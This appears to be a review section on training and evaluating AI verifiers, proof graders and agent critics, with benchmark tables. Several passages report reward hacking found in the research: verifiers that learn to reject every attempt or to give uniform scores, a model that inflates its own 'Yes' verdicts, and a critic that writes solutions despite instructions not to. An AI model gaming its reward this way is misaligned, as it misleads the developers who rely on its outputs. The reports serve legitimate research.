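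In a word problem from the GenRM paper, Tim cancels a 60-dollar cable package and subscribes to Netflix for 10 dollars a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost 10 dollars each with 20% off for the pair. His new bill is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 dollars, so he saves 34. The solution under test applied the discount to 10 dollars instead of 20, as if the word "each" were missing, which put the pair at 8 dollars and the savings at 42. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM's written check calculated the pair's price as 16 dollars and marked the step as wrong, and its average score was 0.0015.

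GenRM found the error by working out what the step should have been. *S2R* (2025) also found existing models checking answers by solving the problem again, but GenRM does this one step at a time, which shows where the error is. GenRM probably learned to do this from its training examples.

Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the checks that GenRM trained on. They discarded checks with wrong verdicts, but a model that guesses still gets half its verdicts right. So they also showed Gemini a reference solution, which was another model-written solution that had reached the known answer. Gemini could compare it with the solution being checked and point to the step where they diverged. GenRM never saw the reference solutions, so it had to learn to find errors from the problem and the solution alone.

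The training also included examples of solving. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L(verifying) + λ L(solving)

where each term measures how badly the model predicts the example texts, and λ sets the weight of the correct solutions relative to the checks. Adding correct solutions improved verification on every task, although too many of them made it worse. Adding written checks also helped the model solve problems: at least one of its attempts was right more often than when it trained on correct solutions alone. That benefit was smaller for school problems than for word puzzles such as sorting lists. A program had written the checks for the puzzles, whereas Gemini's checks could contain errors.

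### From school problems to competition problems

Zhang and colleagues trained GenRM on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and tested it on harder ones. In each test, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote up to 32 solutions to a problem and the verifier chose the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). Choosing at random would solve as many problems on average as a single attempt, so any improvement over a single attempt is due to the verifier.

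On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, GenRM raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%. The next table shows results, in per cent, on the mathematics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The classifier had also trained only on grade-school problems.

| Subject | Single attempt | Classifier chooses | GenRM chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
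| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

GenRM, which writes out its checks, gained 15.6 points in abstract algebra, compared with 12.1 for the classifier, which only outputs a score. Most of the transfer on MMLU therefore came from training on labelled solutions, and the written checks added a few points. The checks helped more on MATH, where GenRM matched the classifier's best result with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

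GenRM's scores may be less decisive on harder problems. In one MATH solution, the solver simplified 3(x − 8)/2 − 1 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. GenRM identified the error, but its average score was 0.438, close to undecided. Best-of-N selection only requires right solutions to score higher than wrong ones, so a verifier can be useful for choosing between solutions even if its verdicts on single solutions are unreliable.

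Gemini 1.0 Pro was also a weak solver by later standards, and weak solvers make errors that are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of solver strength by having untrained verifiers filter the answers of different solvers. Filtering with GPT-4o shrank the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B by 75.7%. With strong solvers, GPT-4o gave only limited gains, and a much smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well. A large gain from selecting among a weak solver's answers is therefore little evidence of how well a verifier would do with a strong one.

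### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

For *Heimdall*, ByteDance used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind CriticGPT, to train a verifier from a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. The verifier reads a problem and a solution, reasons at length, and ends with a verdict. It earns +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, and its reasoning is not scored.

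To collect training data, the developers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write 16 solutions to each competition problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The developers kept only the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. On the others, a verifier can earn the reward by judging how hard the problem looks, without reading the solution. Without this filter, the verifier was less accurate, and the difference grew as training went on.

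Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American math competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5% with training. In fewer than 20 training steps, it overtook OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 80.9% on the same solutions. This quick gain suggests that the starting model already had much of the skill and the first steps brought it out. Later gains came more slowly, as Heimdall's responses grew longer.

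A majority vote over 64 checks raised accuracy to 97.5%. The developers had also used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep, so the 96.0% on AIME 2025 is the fairer figure. The solver got 54.2% of the 2025 problems right, so a verifier that always gave the same verdict would score at most 54.2%, far below 96.0%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a few unusual ones could shift the result.

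Voting across repeated checks of a solution cancels out random slips but not mistakes that Heimdall makes consistently. Some of those mistakes were on fairly easy problems. On one that the solver got right 67% of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions. It was also less accurate on solutions from stronger models, at 90.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had fewer checks per solution to vote with.

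### Choosing an answer with pessimistic verification

Heimdall's developers also used it to choose among a solver's answers. The solver writes N solutions, Heimdall checks each of them M times, and a program groups the solutions by final answer. The simplest rule would pick the answer whose solutions Heimdall accepts most often. But an answer that appears only once may have a high acceptance rate by luck. Pessimistic verification therefore subtracts a penalty, which is larger for rarer answers:

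score = r − α ln(NM) / (nM + 1)

Here r is the share of checks that accept the answer, n is the number of solutions that reach it, and α controls the size of the penalty. The developers set α to 0.1.

Suppose there are 16 solutions with 16 checks each. One answer appears in a single solution, and 15 of its 16 checks accept it, so its acceptance rate r is 0.938. Another appears in ten solutions, and 147 of their 160 checks accept it, so r is 0.919. Subtracting penalties of 0.033 and 0.003 leaves scores of 0.905 and 0.915, so the method picks the second answer despite its lower acceptance rate.

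On AIME 2025, this raised the solver's accuracy from 54.2% to 83.3%, while choosing the most common answer levelled off at 70%. The gain required 256 solutions and more than 16,000 checks per problem. Heimdall could sometimes overrule a majority of the solver's attempts. On four problems, only one of the 256 solutions was right, and Heimdall picked it out on one of them. The other three problems required spatial reasoning, which Heimdall's underlying model was poor at.

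### Two tests graded by people

Heimdall's developers also tested it on proofs, which it had not been trained on. They took ten non-geometry problems from national olympiads of 2024 and 2025 and had the same solver write a proof for each. They changed Heimdall's prompt so that it would check whether every step was correct instead of only the final answer. Experts then graded the proofs and Heimdall's checks.

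Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and found problems in seven of the eight incorrect ones. One of those seven was meant to show that hockey players who keep changing their votes will eventually agree on a captain. Heimdall flagged a step that described the voting process wrongly. It could not have rejected this proof by comparing answers, because the conclusion was true by the terms of the problem.

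This is encouraging but weak evidence. A verifier that rejected everything would have been right on eight of the ten proofs, and catching seven of eight faulty proofs is compatible with a true detection rate from about 47% to nearly 100%. The solver was not strong at proofs, and the one error Heimdall missed was a subtler one, an unstated assumption that the proof relied on.

In the second test, Heimdall checked 8,192 machine-written competition problems and their solutions from NuminaMath, a public training set. It confidently rejected nearly half. The developers inspected ten of the pairs it had rejected in all eight checks and found that it was right about all ten. One was a multiple-choice question whose options did not include the right answer. This suggests that a verifier can find errors in an answer key, but the developers inspected only pairs that Heimdall had rejected every time,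 so the test doesn't show how many flawed pairs it missed.

### Training one system to solve and to check

RLVR labels each of a solver's attempts as right or wrong, so developers can use the same attempts to teach checking. Liu and colleagues did this when training models on both skills, and Chen and colleagues did it in separate phases. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to write a solution and a verdict on it in a single reply. A right solution with a right verdict earns a reward of 1, a right solution with a wrong verdict earns 0.5, and a wrong solution with a right verdict earns 0.25. Training took 51% to 71% as long as with Liu and colleagues' method.

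At first, the models called nearly all their solutions correct. Their verdicts still became more accurate, because more of the solutions were right. The models started to recognise their failures only when their progress at solving problems slowed, because recognising failures was then the remaining way to earn more reward.

The final verdicts score highly on accuracy, but some of the scores are no better than a model would get by giving every solution the same verdict. The table shows the scores of Pan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages. The last column is the score for giving the same verdict throughout a set, using whichever verdict scores higher.

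| Problem set | Problems solved | Verdicts right | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 53.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 70.1 | 59.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Minerva Math | 35.4 | 47.5 | 64.6 |

The model had clearly learned to tell its right solutions from its wrong ones on the first three sets. Its score of 85.8% on AIME is weak evidence of this skill, since it could have scored as much by rejecting every solution. On Minerva Math, it did worse than it would have by giving the same verdict every time. The training problems came from the same collection as MATH500, so skill at self-checking did not transfer equally well to every other source of problems.

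Verifiers learned different shortcuts under other joint training methods. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a separate verifier in turns. Most of the solver's early attempts were wrong, so the verifier soon learned to call every attempt incorrect. *RL Tango* fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was rarer.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs. The model scored both programs, and test cases determined which were right. It drifted towards giving every program a middling score, so the researchers rewarded only scores close to the correct value. The model could also collapse into writing empty programs, because recognising them as wrong earned an easy reward. To prevent this, they used only pairs with at least one correct program.

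Once the researchers had closed off these shortcuts, joint training improved problem-solving in both projects. The solver in *RL Tango* averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. On three coding benchmarks, Singh and colleagues' joint model scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than a model trained only to solve problems, although it had used half its attempts for checking.

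The evidence about checking is more mixed. Singh and colleagues had both models choose the best of 16 of their own programs in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The joint model led by 3.6 points on one benchmark, but it already led by nearly 3 points without this selection. Most of its advantage may therefore come from writing better programs.

*RL Tango* offers better evidence, because it tests the verifier on other models' work. It rewarded the verifier only for its final verdict and the format of its response, not for judging individual steps correctly. The verifier averaged 43.9 on *ProcessBench*, a test of locating errors, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size. Training on verdicts thus seems to have also improved the verifier's ability to locate errors, though its score is far below GPT-4o's 61.9.

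The researchers could track this improvement directly on a simpler task, in which the solver joins the last letters of a list of words and a program can label every step. The verifier judged steps more and more accurately throughout training. In this task, though, a wrong letter usually makes the final answer wrong, so a label for the answer is also good evidence of whether the steps are correct.

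The same experiment showed that a verifier needs fresh mistakes to learn from. When the researchers froze the solver, the verifier's progress soon stalled. Singh and colleagues similarly found that a model that learned to compare its current programs did better than one that learned from programs collected before training.

In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to other subjects. They trained a small model on MATH problems, using reinforcement learning for solving and, as in GenRM, supervised learning for a "Yes" or "No" verdict. On graduate-level physics questions, the model sampled 512 answers to each question and took a vote weighted by its verdicts. Its accuracy was more than 10% higher than that of a model trained only to solve. It also did better on MATH², whose problems each combine two skills from MATH.

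Joint training also made the model somewhat better at solving problems on a single attempt, so checking accounts for only part of these gains. The comparison also put the other model at a disadvantage, because it had to judge solutions with a single word, which it had not been trained to do, and could not write out a check first.

### What a final answer cannot teach

Except in two small tests of Heimdall that people graded, all these projects measured success against known answers or test cases. Most also used known answers to label the training data, and Heimdall's developers used them to filter problems and choose the final model. The results show that a verifier's skill can transfer from easy problems to hard ones, or from mathematics to physics, but not that developers can train or test a verifier without ground truth.

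Labels based on final answers also mark a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through a faulty step, as many solutions in *ProcessBench* do. A verifier that rejects such a solution because of that step loses reward, so training on verdicts could teach it to overlook the faults that matter most in a proof. Heimdall's results on proofs suggest that this need not happen, at least when the verifier is prompted to check every step, but those results come from only ten proofs.

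Pessimistic verification depends on final answers in another way, because it pools the checks of all solutions that reach the same answer. Grouping would not help with proofs, since all proofs of a theorem have the same conclusion whether or not they are valid.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains a model to write responses and judge them against a checklist, using its judgements as the reward for writing. The model can therefore raise its own reward by becoming more willing to answer "Yes" when it judges. The developers kept training its verdicts on labelled examples, but this did not fully solve the problem, and they had to add a penalty for saying "Yes" too often to responses that failed an item. Although the method is meant for tasks without exact answers, it still needed some labels from outside the model to keep its judgements accurate.

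## Does the skill carry over to mathematical proofs?

Practice on problems with known answers does little to help models grade proofs written in ordinary language. Training on graded proofs helps more, although part of the gain comes from stricter grading. Experts can judge such proofs, but a program can't check them by comparing final answers. Heimdall's test on ten proofs was encouraging but too small to show how well a verifier works without a final answer.

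Checking final answers is a poor substitute for having an expert judge the reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the DeepSeek-R1 team) had mathematics graduate students read DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's solutions to 146 competition problems. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), they reached 13 right answers, none by sound reasoning.

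### From short answers to proofs

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly by training three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, each on a different task. The first solved problems and was rewarded for correct final answers. The second judged the steps of short solutions, with human labels from the PRM800K dataset. The third judged the steps of proofs.

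The labels for the proofs came from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Claude model wrote each step in both ordinary language and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Steps before the first failure were labeled correct, and the failing step and all later ones were labeled incorrect. A second model discarded proofs that failed only because of faulty Lean code. The copy being trained saw only the ordinary-language version.

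The table shows how well each copy judged short solutions (F1 on *ProcessBench*) and olympiad proofs (balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs).

| Further training | Short solutions | Olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 71.2 | 52.4 |
| Judging short solutions | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Judging proofs | 74.9 | 66.4 |

Practice at solving problems raised that copy's score on new problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but did not improve its judgement of either kind of work. This is evidence against the idea that models learn to check work as a byproduct of learning to solve problems, though it comes from only one small model that Alibaba had already trained to reason.

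Practice at judging short solutions carried over to proofs only weakly. The copy trained on short solutions accepted about 79% of the olympiad proofs, although human graders had marked only about 30% as fully correct. It did better on *Hard2Verify*, where it scored 63.1, compared with 72.8 for the copy trained on proofs. The original model scored 37.1 there, which is below chance, probably because malformed replies counted as wrong. Part of each copy's gain may therefore come from learning the format.

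The Lean labels were also noisy. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps from each of the two largest classes of steps that the method had labelled as mathematical errors, and judged 13 in each class to be sound. The better verdicts helped little in choosing among proofs. Given 16 attempts at a problem, the copy trained on proofs picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

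### A grader trained on human verdicts

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study led by NVIDIA, used human labels instead. It trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding the model when its verdict matched the human grader's.

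The researchers then tested it on 204 proofs from competitions held in 2025, a harder set with fewer correct proofs. They also tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with final answers, where half the solutions to each problem reached the right answer. For each proof or solution, they took a majority vote over five verdicts. In the next table, a positive verdict means "correct", so recall is the share of correct proofs or solutions that the grader accepts.

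| Test | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs | 22.9 → 54.0 | 99.96 → 94.6 |
| Solutions with final answers | 60.4 → 62.6 | 67.4 → 17.2 |

The grader improved greatly on proofs. For every correct proof in the set, it accepted about 3.4 flawed ones before training and 0.8 afterwards. On final answers, its precision rose by no more than the variation between runs, and it rejected most of the correct solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that training mainly recalibrated the grader, which learned to reject proofs for faults of style, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at following the mathematics.

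Their results with different prompts support this reading. When told to reject any step without rigorous justification, the untrained model reached 57.6% precision and 87.1% recall on the competition proofs, about as good overall as training achieved. Training the model with this strict prompt made it more lenient, lowering precision to 49.7% and raising recall to 95.8%. Training thus moved the model towards the same standard whether it started out lenient or strict.

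The results on final answers look worse than a stricter standard alone would explain. With half the solutions right, the figures imply that the grader accepted about 44% of the wrong ones before training and 10% afterwards. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 62% to 53%. If it had only required stronger evidence of correctness, its precision should have risen clearly, because the solutions it still accepted would have been the most convincing ones. It may have been justified in rejecting some right answers for faulty reasoning, but 37% of the solutions it accepted after training had wrong answers, and a wrong answer always means an error somewhere in the solution.

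Results on a second set of 429 proofs suggest that training also made the model better at grading. Training raised precision on this set from 39.2% to 73.7% and lowered recall from 91.1% to 66.2%. With a variant of the strict prompt, the untrained model reached the same precision, but its recall was only 58.2%, meaning it accepted 8 percentage points fewer of the correct proofs than the trained model did.

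Prompting alone can bring out a good deal of skill at checking proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code to search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find 140 errors in olympiad proofs. Together, twelve prompts caught nearly all of the errors. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was not trivial, because the model had tended to fill gaps silently and then approve the result.

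Some of these prompts also rejected many correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set of 12 checks and accepted a proof only if it passed at least eight. This raised the balanced accuracy of smaller models by up to 9.1 points without any training. A gain of that size after reinforcement learning could therefore come from a skill the model already had.

### Shortcuts in proof benchmarks

A grader can also score well without checking the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The classifier correctly judged 75.3% of the test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

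They then wrote a simple rule that involves no learning. It marks a proof as incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it marks the proof as correct only if the proof contains a separator of three hyphens. This rule scored 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, put these separators between sections.

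If the corpus's training proofs have the same imbalances, reinforcement learning on them rewards the same shortcuts. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning sign in an 8-billion-parameter grader that other researchers had trained on the corpus. The grader scored 82.0% on the corpus's own test but 64.6% on a test that Yang and colleagues built, where the model it started from scored 71.6%.

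The final-answer set in the NVIDIA-led study guards against this problem. Two models each wrote equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to every question, so neither the topic nor the writer's style reveals whether a solution is correct. But the set checks only the final answer, so it needs graded proofs alongside it.

### Catching more errors without more false alarms

Yang and colleagues tried to make shortcuts less useful by training on more varied proofs. They collected 20,904 examples from several competitions, using different models and prompts to write proofs. Three models gave five verdicts in total on each model-written proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed. People checked samples from each batch and rejected any batch in which the models' verdicts were unreliable.

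Reinforcement learning on these verdicts raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labelled proofs. Its accuracy also rose from 70.2% to 81.3% on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, which other researchers had collected.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter version caught about 57% of the flawed proofs, up from 44%, averaged over the researchers' three types of error. Its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct proofs both before and after training. If it had only become stricter, it would have rejected more correct proofs, so it had become better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

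It still passed more than 40% of the flawed proofs. Its gains also shrank to between 1.5 and 3.3 points when the test proofs were in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article, so some of what it had learned depended on how the proofs were written.

### Checking the checker's reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws, so they trained a verifier directly on proof checking. They also used a second verifier to check the first one's analysis, because a reward for verdicts alone doesn't prevent the first from reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason.

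Experts scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward of

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the reply has the required form and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 minus the distance between the predicted score and the expert's. R_meta is the rating given to the analysis by the second verifier, which was trained on experts' ratings. Suppose a proof deserves 0, and the verifier predicts 0 but cites an error that doesn't exist. The score alone would earn the full reward, but an R_meta of 0 reduces the reward to 0.

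With this addition, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained just as accurate. But the second verifier both provided the training reward and measured the quality, so part of the rise may come from the model learning what that verifier tends to approve.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs and assess them itself. The proof's score makes up 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof can still earn 0.24 by accurately describing the proof's faults, but earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

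As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples. The researchers had it analyse each new proof many times and used second-stage checks to confirm the faults it reported. If the checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed none of the reported faults, it received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

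Experts graded the final system's proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. It generated and refined many proofs per problem, and stopped early if one passed all 64 checks. A lenient verifier would have passed flawed proofs, so the experts' grades are good evidence that the checks worked. However, the grades don't separate the effect of checking from the effect of writing better proofs.

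### The best graders of 2026

By 2026, general models had become much better at grading olympiad proofs than the small trained verifiers. On IMO-GradingBench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 66.4% for their own 4-billion-parameter verifier. They only prompted the commercial models, so it is again unclear where the skill came from.

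University-level proofs are harder. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs, some of them for doctoral qualifying exams. They scored models' verdicts on these proofs and also compared the models' reasons with the experts' analysis. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
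|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked sound reasons. The best F1 score for verdicts and reasons together was 65.1. The researchers had selected proofs on which another model's repeated checks disagreed, so these figures probably understate how well models grade ordinary proofs.

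Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier with a reward for matching the experts' analysis. It scored 82.1 on a separate held-out set, well ahead of GPT-5.5, but this score measures only its verdicts. The verifier also accepted a proof only if all eight independent checks approved it, so training accounts for only part of the result.

How well a model grades proofs also depends heavily on whether it has a reference solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 proofs and measured how closely graders agreed on grades from 0 to 7. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Two experts had an agreement score of 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

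Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave models a reference solution and asked them to pass or fail each proof. The leading judges matched human graders on 84% to 88% of 200 proofs, while a judge that failed every proof would have matched them on 71.5%. Requiring three cheap models to agree on a pass reduced false passes, but human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

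False passes matter most when correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 attempts by a weaker model at two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote eliminated the false passes.

Evidence from research mathematics is still limited. A benchmark in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has only 16 refereed proofs, 13 of them flawed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them. In all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. Liu works closely with the system's developers and chose the cases, so the results show that such errors exist but do not establish how often OSVerify finds them.

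### When a program can check the proof

If someone can write a proof in Lean, a small trusted program can check that each step follows. This provides ground truth, so neither the training reward nor the final verdict has to depend on a learned grader. The check works even for proofs too long for anyone to read. Liu recounts that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, and if that statement is a faulty translation, the proof may establish something other than the intended result. After OpenAI released a Lean-certified result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, other researchers disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Learned graders therefore remain useful for comparing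 formal statements with informal ones, and for checking the many proofs that nobody has translated into Lean.

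## Do critics of code and software agents work outside their training tasks?

Some critics of code and software agents work outside their training tasks, though the gains are usually smaller than on the tasks they trained on. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the results. Nobody labels most of those steps as right or wrong. The work can be checked against ground truth only late, for instance when a program passes its tests, and in everyday software work there is often no ground truth to check it against.

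### Rewarding advice by what happens next

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained critics without labelling any critique as good or bad. Their method, Caddie, works as follows:

1. An agent starts a task and pauses at a random step.
2. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 alternative critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
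3. The agent continues from the same point 16 times, once with each critique.
4. Each critique earns 1 if the agent then completes the task and 0 if it fails.
5. A variant of GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the critic, but not the agent.

The reward is noisy because advice that gives the agent a 60% chance of success still goes unrewarded 40% of the time. Averaging the reward over five continuations per critique would cut its standard deviation from √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49 to 0.22, but critics trained that way performed about the same. The reward also measures whether a critique helps rather than whether it is true, so a correct warning that the agent ignores goes unrewarded unless the agent succeeds anyway.

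The critic and the agent both started as the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained separate critics for ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and for two versions of MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In one version the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. During testing, the agent could ask for advice up to three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

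| Task | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, supplied passages | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| MuSiQue, Wikipedia | 10.4 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| ALFWorld | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |

The trained critic outperformed Kimi K3, a larger model that the researchers had only prompted, although its lead with Wikipedia was within the margin of error. It also helped three larger agents it had not trained with, adding 9 to 13 points with supplied passages and 1 to 6 with Wikipedia. Some of the gain may come from the critic learning what the test accepts, since MuSiQue counts an answer as correct only if its wording matches a reference.

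A critic may also learn the weaknesses of one particular agent. Training the agent itself with reinforcement learning raised its score with supplied passages from 21.6% to 49.7%. The original critic had added 25 points before this training but added only 2 afterward. A new critic trained with the improved agent added 14.

### Web research and customer service

Polezhaev and colleagues then tested the two MuSiQue critics on web research questions from DeepDive and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The critics had not trained on either kind of task, and the second agent, Qwen3.8-27B, was also new to them. Figures are again percentages of tasks completed.

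| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained on supplied passages | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, web research | 27.0 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 34.4 |
| 4B, shop | 44.7 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| 4B, airline | 31.3 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 27B, web research | 48.8 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| 27B, shop | 50.3 | 53.8 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| 27B, airline | 74.4 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 78.1 |

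The best evidence of transfer is the comparison with the untrained critic, because it separates the effect of training from the effect of getting any advice. The critic trained on Wikipedia beat the untrained one in all six rows, by 3.7 to 6.3 points. The critic trained on supplied passages was less dependable and made the larger agent worse at web research, possibly because practice with 20 passages is poor preparation for searching the open web.

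These tests were small, with 64 research questions, 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, each run eight times. The larger agent's gain of 3.7 points on airline tasks amounts to six more successes in 160 runs. On shop tasks, the larger agent succeeded in 59.7% of runs with help from Kimi K3, which had no training as a critic, slightly more than with either trained critic.

In one research task, the agent had already found the right paper but had not submitted its title. The untrained critic's feedback was to check an author's affiliations, and the agent used up its remaining budget without giving a valid answer. The trained critic's feedback was to submit the title. Advice to submit an answer helped the larger agent most, since it tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence. The smaller agent tended to stop too early and gained most from suggestions of what to search for next.

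The critic in that example supplied the answer despite instructions not to complete the task. On mathematics problems, this behaviour became dominant within a few hundred training steps, as the critic increasingly wrote solutions for the agent to follow. Writing solutions can earn more reward than giving hints, because a correct solution that the agent always copies earns 1, while a useful hint that leads to success in 70% of attempts earns 0.7 on average. Training then produces a second solver, and a higher success rate no longer shows that the model has learned to critique. The method suits tasks where the agent must still gather information after it gets the advice, although Polezhaev and colleagues warn that tool use alone doesn't rule out the problem.

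### Learning from the few outcomes that developers record

Caddie needs a task that it can restart from the middle many times and score automatically, which real software projects rarely allow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied 151,837 segments of work by coding agents on the OpenHands platform. Each segment runs from a user's request until the agent says it has finished.

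The researchers judged success by whether the project merged the pull request (a proposed set of changes to its code) and by code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version. Merge outcomes were known for 6% of segments and code survival for only 4%. Both measures are imperfect, since a user may rewrite working code or merge a change after repairing it.

To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric of 24 features, such as whether the agent skipped tests or the user asked the agent to undo its work. OpenAI's o3 labelled these features without seeing the outcomes. Wang and colleagues then used supervised training to teach a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features and, where known, the outcome.

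The next table compares critics trained to predict code survival. The AUROC column shows how well each critic's scores separated successful from unsuccessful work on 1,083 real segments. The last column shows how often each critic picked a working fix from eight attempts at a bug in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. It includes only bugs where some attempts worked and others failed.

| Training data | AUROC on real segments | Working fix chosen (%) |
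|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 | 45.6 |
| Real outcomes added | 0.65 | 63.6 |
| Real outcomes and rubric added | 0.69 | 73.8 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9 |

The critic trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance on real work, and it scored only 0.48 at predicting merges on the full test set of 1,547 segments. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is a poor guide to what users keep. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the critic learned from only 4,238 attempts and was also worse than random at choosing fixes on SWE-bench. It may have been a poor critic everywhere, rather than one whose skill failed to transfer.

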